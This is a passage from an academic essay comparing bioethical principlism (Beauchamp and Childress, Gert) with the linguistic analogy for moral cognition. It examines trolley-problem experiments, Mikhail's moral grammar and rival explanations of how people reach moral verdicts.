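Particular moralities apply the shared norms in more detail, and they differ because people's circumstances, histories and beliefs differ. Beauchamp accepts that two hospitals may have quite different rules about informed consent, as long as both sets of rules derive from respect for autonomy and do not violate it. He says detailed rules for research on human subjects have become international, and that every country conducting such research now accepts that researchers must disclose relevant information, obtain voluntary consent, avoid excessive risk and submit their plans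 to an ethics committee.

### How well the grammar analogy fits

Beauchamp and Childress do not seem to rely on the comparison with grammar. In his 2016 lecture, Beauchamp never mentions it and instead compares morality to a landscape. Just as a landscape would not be the same without its most prominent rocks or trees, ethics would no longer be what we know without a basic principle such as keeping promises. Unlike the grammar analogy, which is about how people know morality, this comparison is about what morality contains.

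Beauchamp and Childress also write that all persons living a moral life "know several rules that are usually binding", such as not to lie, steal or kill. Mikhail would call these express principles. Most people could list a few of them if asked, whereas most English speakers could not state the rules for ordering adjectives.

Gert's rules are just as familiar, but he thinks they belong to a single system, along with a procedure for deciding when to break them. Beauchamp and Childress do not expect their norms to form such a system. They follow the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several separate duties, each binding unless a weightier one conflicts with it, and that no formula ranks them. On this view there is less of a hidden system to reconstruct. The part people cannot fully state is how they decide between conflicting norms, which Ross's followers would call judgement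 and not analyse further.

The grammar analogy suggests looking for the principles behind that judgement, but there may be none that anyone could write down. *Principlism uncodifiability and the problem of specification* defends the view that nobody can fully spell out how the moral features of a situation depend on its other features. If so, Gert's modest claim could still be true, because people would know more about morality than they can say, but nobody could ever finish his project of writing out the system.

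### From a general norm to a verdict

"Respect people's decisions" is too general to settle what a doctor should do in a particular case. Beauchamp and Childress address this with two methods, specification and balancing. In *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, Beauchamp (2003) defines specification as making a general norm less indeterminate, so that it guides action better, while keeping its original moral commitment. This means adding details about when the norm applies, to whom, and how people may act on it. Beauchamp and Childress borrowed the method from the philosopher Henry Richardson.

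Balancing means working out which norm should prevail when two conflict. *Compassionate Principlism* repeats the book's example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late. She considers how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go another time, and whether a colleague could take the patient. Beauchamp and Childress recommend balancing for particular cases like this one and specification for developing policies.

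People could easily use balancing to justify what they already wanted to do, so Beauchamp and Childress attach conditions to it. A person who overrides one norm in favor of another must have good reasons for doing so, a realistic chance of achieving the aim, and no morally better alternative. She must also infringe the overridden norm no more than the aim requires, minimize the bad effects, and treat everyone affected impartially.

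Suppose a competent adult with a bleeding ulcer refuses a blood transfusion because he is a Jehovah's Witness and his faith forbids it. He will probably die without one. Beneficence supports giving the transfusion, but respect for autonomy supports withholding it. One could specify respect for autonomy as "do not treat a competent adult who refuses freely and understands what may happen to him if he refuses". The doctor can then check whether his refusal meets these conditions. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* stresses that she must make the consequences of refusing clear, and she might also ask him again when no relatives or church elders are in the room. If she then specifies beneficence as "give life-saving treatment to patients who accept it", the two norms no longer conflict, and she must not transfuse him.

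A doctor who thinks this narrows beneficence too far would have to balance the norms instead. Saving his life is a good reason for a transfusion, and the transfusion would probably work. But giving it would require restraining, sedating or deceiving him, which is a large infringement, and she may be able to stop the bleeding without blood. The conditions therefore favour accepting his refusal, though they do not prove that she should. Someone who gave enough weight to survival could reply that no smaller infringement would save him. Beauchamp concludes that the man has a reasonable basis for refusing, because he autonomously chose the authority of his religious institution.

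When Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion for their child, Beauchamp reaches the opposite verdict and holds that overruling the parents is morally required, not merely permitted. The medical facts could be the same in both cases, but a young child has not chosen the faith, and the parents are deciding about a life other than their own. One might specify their authority as "let parents decide about treatment unless the child would probably die without it".

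The outcome in the adult's case depended mostly on how the principle was worded. "Respect a competent adult's refusal unless it will probably kill him" is also a narrower version of the same principle, and it requires the transfusion. Beauchamp could object that this version abandons the original commitment where it matters most. A doctor who disagreed could make the same objection to a version of beneficence that lets a man die of a treatable ulcer.

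### Principles as chapter headings

Gert, Clouser and Culver argue that a genuine principle is shorthand for a theory, and that the four principles are not. Someone unsure what Mill's principle of utility requires can consult utilitarianism, but the four principles have no comparable theory to consult. In the critics' view, they are chapter headings that remind people of topics to think about, and so provide "a guide only when no guide is needed". Their main example is the principle of justice, which recommends a fair distribution without specifying what is fair. Clouser (1995), in *Common Morality as an Alternative to Principlism*, writes that the principles have no content of their own. Clouser and his colleagues also complain of an "anthology syndrome", in which doctors are given pieces of Kant, Mill and Rawls and left to pick whichever they like.

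In the eighth edition, Beauchamp and Childress concede much of this. They say they have constructed neither a general ethical theory nor a complete theory of common morality, and that it would be unreasonable to expect more than "a classification scheme" until someone specifies the principles and connects them to other norms. But they do not regard this as a defect. As early as the fourth edition, they argued that no system could list every conflict in advance, and that a framework that calls for specification is better than one that tries to do without it.

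Annoni adds in their defence that nobody starts deliberating from nothing. A doctor can already draw on moral intuitions, the law, professional norms and the common morality, and these give the principles content. Annoni still thinks the defence fails, because it explains where the content comes from but not why it should have any authority.

Respect for autonomy is compatible with either verdict on the man with the ulcer, so researchers could not test the bare principle against people's judgements, though they could test a specified version of it. Similarly, in grammar, sorting words into nouns, verbs and adjectives is useful, but it does not determine which sentences are English, so no speaker's judgement could refute it.

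### Choosing between specifications

If the content lies in the specifications, it matters a great deal who makes them and how. Gert, Clouser and Culver object that each hospital or specialty can specify the principles differently, so nobody can know what respect for autonomy requires in general. This would make morality partly private instead of public. They also object that two people can follow the method faithfully, reach opposite conclusions and have no impartial way to decide between them.

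Arras gives active euthanasia as an example of such a conflict, in which both sides start from the norm "do not kill." Supporters can specify the norm so that it permits killing a competent dying patient who is in great pain and explicitly asks to be killed. Opponents can keep the prohibition whenever a permissive policy would predictably do more harm than good.

Annoni finds that Beauchamp and Childress do not directly answer the charge that specification makes morality private, and thinks this is because they do not believe medical ethics has to be a public system in Gert's sense. They expect different specifications to converge as people compare similar cases and adjust their views. Annoni answers that a profession may converge on what suits it. A physician who wonders whether to withhold information from a patient acts as advocate, arbiter and judge in her own case. On a larger scale,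 mainly doctors drafted and approved the recent revision of the World Medical Association's International Code of Medical Ethics, which regulates doctors.

Annoni concludes that Beauchamp and Childress face a dilemma. They could adopt a real test of impartiality, but that would require at least a minimal moral theory, which they refuse to supply. Or they could leave everything to agreement among the people involved, who might agree to discard the four principles.

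The dilemma is probably less severe than Annoni makes it. Beauchamp and Childress already require impartiality when norms are balanced, and the sixth edition's rule about equal moral consideration gives them some help in saying what that means. They could also borrow Gert's publicity test without the rest of his theory. The doctor who told a patient that her scan was clear when it showed cancer might specify respect for autonomy as "tell patients as much as they can bear to hear". If he had to ask what would happen once every patient knew that rule, he would see what was wrong with it.

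The same test would not settle the argument about euthanasia, since people who accept the test can still disagree about the effects of a permissive policy. Gert allows for such disagreements and complained that Beauchamp and Childress could not explain them. Arras calls this complaint false, because conflicting specifications of one norm are an obvious explanation. He also regards specification and Gert's list of morally relevant features as roughly the same way of fitting general norms to particular cases. Gert's advantage is therefore the fairly narrow one of having a check against exceptions that work only while other people do not know about them.

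### Rules, ideals and professional duties

Gert, Clouser and Culver also accuse Beauchamp and Childress of failing to separate what morality requires from what it only encourages. In their view, only nonmaleficence is properly a rule. They count most of beneficence as an ideal, pointing out that morality does not require anyone to work for Oxfam or Amnesty International. Respect for autonomy mixes a requirement with an ideal. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarises it as a negative obligation not to control people's autonomous actions and a positive obligation to inform them, make sure they understand and foster their decision-making. The critics accept the negative obligation, which their own rules against deceiving people and depriving them of freedom already cover, but deny that there is a general duty to promote everyone's autonomy.

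Beauchamp and Childress reply in the eighth edition that this "distorts the common morality", which requires some acts of beneficence and recommends others as ideals. They quote Gert's admission that one must help when "a child collapses in your arms". They also argue that keeping patients free from manipulation, which even Gert wants, requires doctors to have some obligation to inform them. Annoni thinks they make too much of the collapsing child, because that duty is the only exception in Gert's system.

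An exception does not establish a general duty, but people may not draw Gert's distinction, even though it is tidy. To find out, one would have to ask them about cases between the collapsing child and a career at Oxfam, varying the burden on the helper and the harm at stake.

Annoni gives more weight to a concession that Gert, Clouser and Culver make in passing, that positive duties to help patients would make sense as professional duties of health care workers. A nurse, unlike a visitor on the same ward, has to relieve a patient's pain. Annoni infers that medical ethics cannot be derived from common morality alone, and that this undermines the complaint about rules and ideals.

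Gert's system does include such duties, because one of his ten rules prohibits neglecting them, and Clouser accepted in 1995 that professions interpret the rules and ideals more specifically. But the rule does not specify what a nurse's duties are, and one has to look at nursing to find out. Annoni is right about this, though it is no objection to Gert's account of what morality requires of people who are not nurses.

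Annoni traces the dispute to different starting points. Gert and his colleagues begin with a theory of morality and apply it to medicine, while Beauchamp and Childress begin with medical problems and look for principles that organise them. Beauchamp and Childress's four principles go back in part to a commission that the US Congress created in 1974 to protect research subjects. Its Belmont Report set out three principles, which Gert, Clouser and Culver regard as abstractions from existing guidelines. They acknowledge that the general wording allowed the commission's members to reach a consensus, since they would never have agreed on a more detailed account. Annoni suggests combining the approaches, with Gert's system as the base and the four principles helping to spell out professional duties.

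The commission's success is weak evidence for a shared moral competence. People who would decide many cases differently can all sign a statement in favour of beneficence. The more general the wording, the less we can infer from their signatures about the principles that produce their judgements.

### Common morality as a foundation

Arras welcomes the move from philosophical theory to everyday moral experience, but he objects to the special status that Beauchamp and Childress then give to common morality. Wide reflective equilibrium, as Rawls and his followers understand it, leaves every judgement and principle open to revision. Beauchamp and Childress use the method for everything they build on the common morality but exempt the common morality itself.

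Beauchamp and Childress want something firmer than coherence because a set of norms can be coherent and still be a code for robbers. Their example is the "Pirates' Creed" of about 1640, which set out how pirates should share their spoils and punish offences. Arras agrees, but points out that wide reflective equilibrium already requires people to take account of other moral outlooks and of background theories about society, so a pirate would have to reconcile the creed with those too.

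Arras also doubts that the foundation helps much. Both sides in the euthanasia debate can trace their position back to "do not kill", so the common origin gives neither an advantage. Judgements that once seemed firm also change, as attitudes to homosexuality have. Beauchamp and Childress seriously doubt that the basic norms will ever change, but they admit that people have come to apply them more widely, such as to women and minorities. Azambuja and Garrafa report that Beauchamp, writing alone, allows that one or two norms may occasionally change as long as the overall objectives of morality stay the same.

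For Arras, this is a peripheral problem in a book whose main achievement is its discussion of cases. It is more serious for anyone hoping to find a moral grammar in the book. A linguist would drop a rule that speakers recite if it failed to match what they accept, but Beauchamp and Childress treat the recited moral rules as fixed. If people who all say "do not kill" excuse some killings and condemn others on grounds they cannot state, a description of their moral competence would have to state those grounds.

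## Evidence that people judge by principles they cannot state

### The argument for a moral grammar

People readily judge acts they have never come across before. If a lodger gives his landlady's parrot brandy so that it will stop repeating his telephone calls, most listeners will have an opinion at once, though none of them has ever considered such a case. Mikhail thinks this ability needs the same explanation as the ability to understand a new sentence. Phelan, in *Elements of Moral Cognition*, a review of Mikhail's book of the same name, explains the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

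1. A person can judge an unlimited number of new acts permissible or impermissible.
2. These judgements come quickly and form a pattern that is stable enough for others to predict.
3. No finite mind can store a separate verdict for every act.
4. The best explanation is that the mind stores a limited set of principles and applies them to a description of each act.

Mikhail calls the stored system a moral grammar and expects it to be largely unconscious. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a critic can resist it by offering another explanation or by denying that moral judgement is as regular as Mikhail says.

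The conclusion may be weaker than the word "grammar" suggests. Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, a doctoral thesis that defends the comparison with language, accepts that people judge by principles but doubts that these principles generate anything in the way grammatical rules do. The rules of English can produce unlimited sentences because one phrase can contain another of the same kind. People can also imagine unlimited acts, but they can do so without judging them, and when they do judge, they choose from only a few verdicts. Someone whose only principle was that an act is permissible if it increases overall happiness could judge any act whose effects she could estimate, which would satisfy the argument even though nobody would call her principle a grammar.

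Kürthy also reports an objection to the analogy by the cognitive scientists Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob. They argue that a grammar works in both directions, since speakers go from a thought to sounds and listeners go from the sounds back to the thought. Moral judgment goes only from a case to a verdict, because nobody could work out the case of the lodger and the parrot from the verdict "wrong".

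People might instead judge new cases by their resemblance to old ones. A listener might condemn the lodger because his act reminds her of a boy she once saw tormenting a cat. With enough remembered examples and some measure of resemblance, she could also judge an unlimited number of new acts. The best evidence against this explanation would be pairs of cases that look very alike but that people judge differently.

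The claim that people's moral verdicts are regular also needs qualifying. The lecture notes *A Linguistic Analogy* point out that verdicts on a pair of moral dilemmas sometimes depend on which one people read first, even among professional philosophers. Mikhail's theory does not predict this, though he could attribute it to performance if he had independent evidence that the order of the dilemmas disturbs people's judgement. On some other questions, most people have no quick verdict. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman give the example of stem cell research, about which most people want to hear the details and think them over. The argument therefore applies best to familiar kinds of harm, which most of the experiments have studied.

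### Judgements without justifications

According to Cushman and Greene (2011), psychologists long assumed that ordinary people judge by principles they can state. Lawrence Kohlberg, the best known of them, traced children's moral development through the reasons they gave. If the assumption is right, people who judge two cases differently should usually be able to say why.

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested this in *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications* using versions of the trolley problem, which philosophers have argued about since Philippa Foot described it in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone nearby can save them by doing something that will kill one. Visitors to a website read four versions and a control story with no moral conflict, and said whether it was permissible to act.

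| Case | What the person nearby can do | Participants who called it permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Turn the trolley onto a side track where one person is standing | 89% |
| Footbridge | Shove a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley | 11% |
| Loop | Turn the trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main one, where a heavy man's body will slow it | 55% |
| Weight | Turn the trolley onto the same kind of loop, where a heavy object will slow it, though a man is standing in front of the object | 72% |

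The percentages come from some 5,000 people, mostly in English-speaking countries. The researchers counted only the first dilemma each participant answered, so that nobody could adjust a later answer to match an earlier one. The difference between responses to the switch and footbridge dilemmas appeared whatever the participants' age, sex, education or religion. Hauser and colleagues thought this would be surprising if people reasoned consciously from principles, since people with different educations and religions would probably use different principles.

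The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, explains these results better than "never kill" or "save as many as you can", each of which gives the same verdict in all four cases. Under this principle, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The loop and weight cases are almost a minimal pair for testing it. In both, someone throws a switch, a trolley changes course and a man dies, but only in the loop case does the rescue depend on the trolley hitting him.

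Hauser and colleagues then asked participants who had judged two cases differently to justify the difference. They accepted any real factual difference between the stories as sufficient. Even so, only 30 per cent of participants gave a sufficient justification for distinguishing the switch from the footbridge, and 13 per cent for distinguishing the loop from the weight. Some of the others cited "a gut feeling". Some counted lives in one case and said that killing is wrong in the other, without explaining why each consideration applied only there. Others changed the story, for instance by objecting that a man's body cannot stop a trolley. People who had studied moral philosophy did better, but age, sex and religion made no difference.

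The switch and footbridge results are strong evidence that most people distinguish the two cases and that many cannot say how. The loop and weight results support a weaker conclusion. Different people answered the two questions, and a gap of 17 percentage points could arise even if only 17 people in 100 would have judged the two cases differently. The experiment therefore does not show that most people use the principle of double effect without knowing it.

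Other studies have confirmed the judgements more than the justifications. Mikhail and colleagues obtained almost the same pattern with paper questionnaires in 1998. In 2018, a large replication project called Many Labs 2 repeated both comparisons and found both differences again, though the difference between the loop and the weight was much smaller than the other. The project did not collect justifications.

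### Principles that people can state

Some principles are easier to state than others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three at once:

- Harm that someone causes by acting is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act.
- Harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than the same harm foreseen as a side effect.
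- Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than the same harm without contact.

The researchers wrote 32 scenarios and arranged them in 18 pairs, each designed to isolate one of the principles. Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, report that about 300 people took part, largely from English-speaking Western countries, and that their judgements fitted the principles in 17 of the 18 pairs. When asked to justify their judgements, 80 per cent of participants identified the difference between acting and failing to act, 60 per cent identified physical contact, and only 30 per cent identified the difference between means and side effects.

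In Mikhail's terms, all three seem to be operative principles, but the one about means and side effects is an express principle for only a minority of people. Moral competence therefore seems to include some distinctions that a researcher could identify by asking people to explain their judgments, and others that she would have to infer from their verdicts.

Gert's ninth question, whether a person acts intentionally or only knowingly, is close to the distinction that most participants could not state. This supports his modest claim that people use more of morality than they can describe. But Gert also expected people to recognise the system when they saw it written down, and these experiments did not test that. Hauser and colleagues considered giving participants a list of possible justifications but decided against it, because they might choose the right one as an afterthought.

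People find the principle about acting and failing to act the easiest to state, and it also seems the easiest for them to give up. When participants in Bartels (2008) considered a decision that caused harm together with one that allowed it, their approval depended on the total harm and no longer on whether someone had caused or allowed it. By contrast, a speaker who sees "it is easy to please John" next to "it is eager to please John" still hears the difference, and linguists set sentences side by side to make such differences clearer.

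### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt popularised the term "moral dumbfounding" for holding firmly to a moral verdict without being able to find a reason for it. His best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. In interviews that Haidt conducted with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, participants who condemned the pair often mentioned birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these, many withdrew the reason but kept the verdict. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) cite this work, along with the trolley experiments, as evidence that people cannot give a rational basis for many of their strong moral convictions.

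Edward Royzman and colleagues disputed this in 2015. They found that many participants did not believe the story's claim that nobody would be harmed. Someone who thinks incest will probably end badly has an ordinary reason to condemn it. Once the researchers accounted for such doubts, few participants seemed to lack a reason. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later found people who admitted they had none, but the number depended on what the researchers counted as dumbfounding.

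Even the clearest case of dumbfounding would show only that people cannot explain a judgment, while the grammar analogy also requires that a hidden principle produced it. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark and cannot say why may be using such a principle, or may simply feel disgusted. The trolley experiments are better evidence because participants' judgments follow a pattern across several cases that they cannot explain. Royzman's criticism applies to these experiments too, though, since a participant who doubts that a man could stop a trolley is judging a different story from the one the researchers wrote.

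### How Mikhail derives a verdict

A trolley story normally says what people do and what happens next. It does not say which events are means and which are side effects, and it may not say what anyone intends. Mikhail argues that readers must supply this structure themselves before any moral rule can apply. His model has rules for converting a story into a structured description and further rules for judging the result. As Phelan describes it, the mind works through these steps unconsciously:

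1. It puts the events in order of time.
2. It connects causes with effects, including the effects of doing nothing.
3. It marks the effects as good or bad.
4. It works out what the person intends. Unless the story suggests otherwise, it presumes good will, so that the person pursues the good effects and tries to avoid the bad ones.
5. It classifies harmful acts in roughly legal terms, such as homicide or battery (harmful contact without consent), and labels each as an end, a means or a side effect.
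6. It applies the moral rules to the finished description.

The rules include prohibitions on intentional battery and homicide, a principle about rescuing people, and the principle of double effect. In Mikhail's version, double effect permits an otherwise prohibited act if four conditions are met. The person must not directly intend the prohibited act itself, and must directly intend the good effects and not the bad ones. The good effects must outweigh the bad, and there must be no morally better alternative.

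In the switch case, a bystander throws a switch that turns the trolley away from five people, and it then hits and kills one man. Saving the five is good, and hitting and killing the man are both bad. Under the model's presumption of good will, the bystander's end is to save the five. His means are throwing the switch and turning the trolley, which are neutral in themselves. The five are safe as soon as the trolley turns, and they would still be safe if the man jumped clear, so hitting and killing him are side effects that the bystander does not directly intend. Five lives outweigh one, and he has no better option. All four conditions hold, so he may throw the switch.

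In the footbridge case, the bystander throws a large man off the bridge so that the trolley hits him and slows enough for the five to escape. His goal is as good as before and the numbers are the same. But he saves the five only through what he does to the man's body. The model treats touching the man, throwing him and causing the trolley to hit him as three batteries. All three are means, so the bystander directly intends them. The act breaks the rule against intentional battery, and the principle of double effect cannot excuse it, however many people it saves.

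A rule against intentional killing could not by itself explain why people condemn the bystander on the bridge, but the rule about battery helps explain it. The bystander needs the trolley to hit the man, but he doesn't need the man to die, because the five would still escape if the man survived the collision. A person who judged only by whether someone intended a death might therefore excuse the bystander.

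The model treats the other two cases the same way. In the loop case, the collision with the man slows the trolley, so it is an intended battery and the act is impermissible. In the weight case, the heavy object slows the trolley and the collision with the man is a side effect, so the act is permissible.

### Where the model fits badly

The model's verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases match what the great majority of people say, but its verdicts on the loop and weight cases match only small majorities. In Mikhail's results, which Phelan reports, 52 per cent of participants thought it impermissible to throw the switch in the loop case, and 62 per cent thought it permissible in the weight case. Mikhail treats the more common answer as the considered judgement, the one that reveals moral competence. Phelan objects that the responses to these two cases are much more like each other than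 like the responses to the clearer cases, and that Mikhail's choice conveniently suits the model.

The website experiment strengthens this objection, because 55 per cent of its participants thought it permissible to throw the switch in the loop case. If we take the majority's answer as evidence of competence, the two samples are evidence of opposite competences. Linguists seldom have this problem, since speakers of a language agree about most of the sentences that linguists use as evidence. When people divide almost evenly, it may be better to conclude that they do not all judge by the same principle, or that they give a shared principle different weight.

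Phelan also finds a gap in the model's account of what people do knowingly. Mikhail provisionally defines a person as knowingly bringing about any later event that his act causes. A small boy who hits a ball for the first time and breaks a neighbour's window would then count as breaking it knowingly. Mikhail avoids such results by assuming that everyone in his trolley stories knows what will happen.

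That assumption affects the count of batteries. Ten per cent of participants accepted pushing the man off the bridge, but 37 per cent accepted throwing a switch that drops him off it. Under the model, the push involves three intentional batteries and the drop involves two, because dropping him does not involve touching him. Phelan doubts that people think of the first touch as a battery that the bystander knowingly commits. If they don't, the count is the same in both cases and the model cannot explain the difference in acceptance. Even if they do, a rule that forbids battery does not explain why more people accept two batteries than three.

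Experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues suggest a different explanation. They varied how the bystander gets the man off the bridge. Kürthy reports that pushing him by hand was acceptable to 31 per cent of 154 people, and pushing him with a pole to 31 per cent of 72. Dropping him with a switch on the bridge was acceptable to 59 per cent of 160, and doing so from a distance to 61 per cent of 82. Personal force, which roughly means that the bystander moves the victim with his own muscles, lowered approval. Touching the man or standing near him made no difference.

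Many participants in the experiment by Cushman and colleagues explained their judgements by physical contact. The minimal pair involving the pole suggests that they may have been naming something that usually accompanies the real cause. If so, an express principle can predict most of a person's verdicts and still be slightly wrong about what produces them.

Personal force does not replace the distinction between means and side effects. The man is a means in all four of Greene's cases, and even the more accepted ones received much less approval than the ordinary switch case, which 85 to 87 per cent of people accepted in other studies. Kürthy adds that the effect of force in Greene's further tests depended on whether the harm was intentional. An accurate description of people's judgements would therefore need both factors, though few people would defend a moral principle based on whether someone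 uses their own muscles.

### Emotion in place of a moral grammar

In *Resisting the Linguistic Analogy*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz explains the same verdicts through emotion. On his account, a person who judges that stealing is wrong has a lasting disposition to feel angry at thieves and to feel guilty if she steals. The judgement consists of these feelings, which are neither its cause nor its effect. The rules behind them are simple and conscious, for example that it is horrible to kill someone intentionally and pretty bad to let someone die.

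Prinz argues that people feel more strongly about killing than about failing to help, especially when the killing is vivid and close to a typical killing. Shoving a man off a bridge has both features, so most people condemn it. Diverting a trolley is neither vivid nor close to a typical killing, since nobody attacks the victim and the person at the switch need not want him dead. In the loop case, the bystander has to intend the trolley to crush the man, which brings the act closer to a typical killing than in the weight case, where the death is only a by-product.

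This account also addresses a result that double effect does not explain. The death is a side effect in both the switch case and the weight case, yet 89 per cent of people accepted the first act and only 72 per cent the second. Prinz suggests that the weight story draws more attention to the victim, partly because it introduces him in a sentence of twenty words, compared with ten in the switch story. Researchers could test this by lengthening the sentence in the switch story.

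In their reply, Hauser and colleagues describe six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that links emotion to decisions. These patients were more willing than other people to approve of acts like throwing a man off a bridge to save five. But they judged less personal cases, and the easier personal ones, much as everyone else did. Emotion thus seems to strongly influence some moral judgements, but people with impaired emotion still make many others normally. The sample is small, though, and Prinz could answer that the patients had not lost all emotion.

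Hauser and colleagues also argue that Prinz still has to explain what determines which events arouse moral anger, since people who stub a toe feel angry without thinking that anyone has done wrong. They conclude that his "sentiment" is the moral faculty under another name. This conclusion is too strong, because Prinz thinks that people pick out intentions and harms with the general abilities they use to understand any action, and that they learn which actions to be angry about. But his explanation of the loop case depends on what the bystander has to intend. Any description of how people judge would therefore have to include this distinction about intention, whether it belongs to a moral rule or to people's idea of a typical killing.

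Prinz also says that poor justifications are evidence of unconscious rules only if those rules are principles that would justify a verdict. Someone may know that she thinks intentional killing is horrible and still be unable to say why one trolley story strikes her as worse than another.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In 1970, the American philosopher W. V. Quine raised an objection to Chomsky that also applies to Mikhail. Quine distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. A rule fits behaviour if it describes it correctly, as Kepler's laws describe the motion of the planets, but it guides only people who know it and can state it. When two grammars fit the same sentences, Quine could not see what it would mean to say that speakers who can state neither follow one rather than the other. By his standard, the principle about means and side effects might guide the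 30 per cent of participants who could identify it, but it would only fit the judgments of the rest.

In a commentary on Hauser and colleagues, the philosopher Ron Mallon similarly argues that finding principles that capture people's moral judgements does not ensure finding the mental processes that produce them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who suggests that judgements that fit double effect might result from two separate abilities: following a rule against intended harm, such as "do not kill", and weighing good outcomes against bad ones in general. If people judge an act permissible only when it does not break such a rule and its bad outcomes do not outweigh the good, their judgements will fit double effect even though the principle itself is stored nowhere in their minds.

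On this view, some of the justifications that the researchers marked as insufficient may have been fairly accurate. Participants who justified their switch judgment by counting lives and their footbridge judgment by saying that killing is wrong could have been reporting the two abilities that produced those judgments. Mallon thinks such answers, if they reflect people's real reasons at all, are evidence against a single moral faculty.

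Hauser and colleagues accept that describing judgements differs from explaining them. They say they are looking for principles in people's heads, and that finding principles that fit the judgements is the first step. They admit they cannot yet tell whether their three principles belong to a moral faculty or to more general ways of understanding actions, and they propose looking for the same distinctions outside morality. Kürthy describes a suitable case, in which one man makes himself look stupid in order to become famous and another merely foresees that he will look stupid on the way to fame. If people think the first plan more foolish than the second, the distinction between means and side effects is not specifically moral.

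Quine's two categories are probably too few. If someone's verdict changes whenever a harm changes from a side effect to a means, even in stories she has never read, her thinking must depend on that difference in some way, whether or not she can state it. Experiments can help to determine how. If Nichols is right, for example, a distracting task might make people worse at weighing outcomes without changing their reaction to intended harm.

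Researchers most need to know how people reach moral verdicts when predicting those verdicts for new kinds of cases. Two rules may imply the same verdict in every trolley story but different verdicts in a hospital case, and researchers could tell which rule to trust there only if they knew the process people use.

### Whether moral competence consists of rules at all

The philosopher Quill Kukla goes further than Quine or Mallon. In a 2014 paper about Beauchamp and Childress, Kukla argued that common morality is better understood as embodied practice than as a set of principles. On this view, people share a practical skill in living with others. A good neighbour knows when to knock on a widow's door and when to leave her alone, and this knowledge may not follow from any list of norms. Beauchamp published a reply, and in his 2016 lecture he still described common morality as a set of universal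 norms.

The trolley experiments cannot show whether Beauchamp's or Kukla's view is right, because they record only verdicts on written stories, and a person might judge stories very well and still treat others badly. A supporter of Beauchamp can point out that people also criticise practices, including their own, and need some standard to do so. Kukla's view is most plausible for tact and kindness and least plausible for promises and theft, where people do cite rules to one another. Smith similarly compared only the rules of justice to grammar.

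In *The Natural Logic of Morals and of Laws*, the linguist Ray Jackendoff (2009) is sympathetic to the idea of a moral grammar but finds Rawls's comparison "a bit shallow". People learn a language to communicate, and their ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical is a by-product. Moral judgement, by contrast, is the purpose of moral competence. People use it to decide what to do, whom to trust and how to treat one another. Kürthy makes the related point that a sentence sounds ungrammatical when the listener fails to analyse it, whereas an act seems wrong when the analysis has succeeded.

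Jackendoff stresses that moral judgements affect reputations. Someone who tells a researcher that he would push the man off the bridge may worry about how this makes him look, whereas few people care whether others agree with them that "the red big dog" sounds wrong. Moral verdicts are closer than grammatical ones to the competence researchers want to study, but people have more reason to distort their answers.

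Jackendoff also complains that trolley problems test little besides "don't hurt people". Moral systems also deal with fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and even the rule against hurting people depends on who they are. He suggests putting enemy spies or a member of one's own family on the track. Mikhail's model has no step for checking whether the victim is a friend or an enemy, so it would need one if such details changed people's verdicts.

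The comparison with grammar is weakest where adults teach moral rules. Parents tell a child not to hit her brother, to share her sweets and to tell the truth, but they seldom tell her where an adjective goes. Prinz points out that adults also punish and scold children for moral mistakes, whereas children usually learn to speak without much correction. At least part of moral competence therefore consists of rules that people were taught explicitly and can state. This helps to explain why Beauchamp and Childress could write down a list that nearly everyone recognises.

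The experiments suggest that people apply these familiar rules using distinctions nobody taught them. Prinz agrees that no parent explains why pushing a man off a footbridge is worse than diverting a trolley towards him, though he thinks children may extrapolate the difference from cases adults did explain.

Hauser and colleagues suspect that people who discover the principles behind their moral judgements will start to judge differently, whereas linguists talk like everyone else even after years of studying syntax. A participant who has just read about double effect may begin to apply it deliberately, or may decide that it is indefensible and try to ignore it. Researchers who want to know how people ordinarily judge therefore have to collect their verdicts before explaining the principle.

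## How far moral norms are shared across people and cultures

Gert claims to describe a morality that everyone shares, as do Beauchamp and Childress, but most participants in psychologists' trolley studies live in English-speaking countries. To test the claim, one first has to decide which parts of morality people would need to share, because they can agree about one part and disagree about another.

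Imagine three villages where everyone says stealing is wrong. In the first, a man who takes his neighbour's goat by mistake owes only an apology. The second treats him as a thief, because the neighbour has lost the goat either way. These two share a general norm but disagree about which features of an act matter. People in the third village excuse mistakes, but they would rather suffer a broken arm than lose a goat, so they punish goat thieves more harshly than brawlers. They rank harms differently from people elsewhere. Yet all three may reach the same verdict on a man who drives off a whole herd at night.

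| What people might share | Does Gert need it? | Do Beauchamp and Childress need it? |
|---|---|---|
| General norms | Yes, the ten rules | Yes, the norms of common morality |
| Relevant features | Yes, the ten questions | No, communities may specify a norm differently |
| Ranking of harms | No, but everyone must count the same things as harms | No |
| Verdicts on cases | Only in clear cases, such as hurting someone for fun | Only for plain violations of a norm |

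Annoni traces the difference to older traditions. Gert follows natural law theorists, particularly Thomas Hobbes, in treating morality as a system that every moral agent already knows. Beauchamp and Childress, following Ross, take common morality to be whatever norms human communities happen to recognise. Gert therefore has more to prove, because evidence that people everywhere condemn theft would support Beauchamp and Childress but leave most of Gert's system untested.

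### One language, dialects or a family of languages

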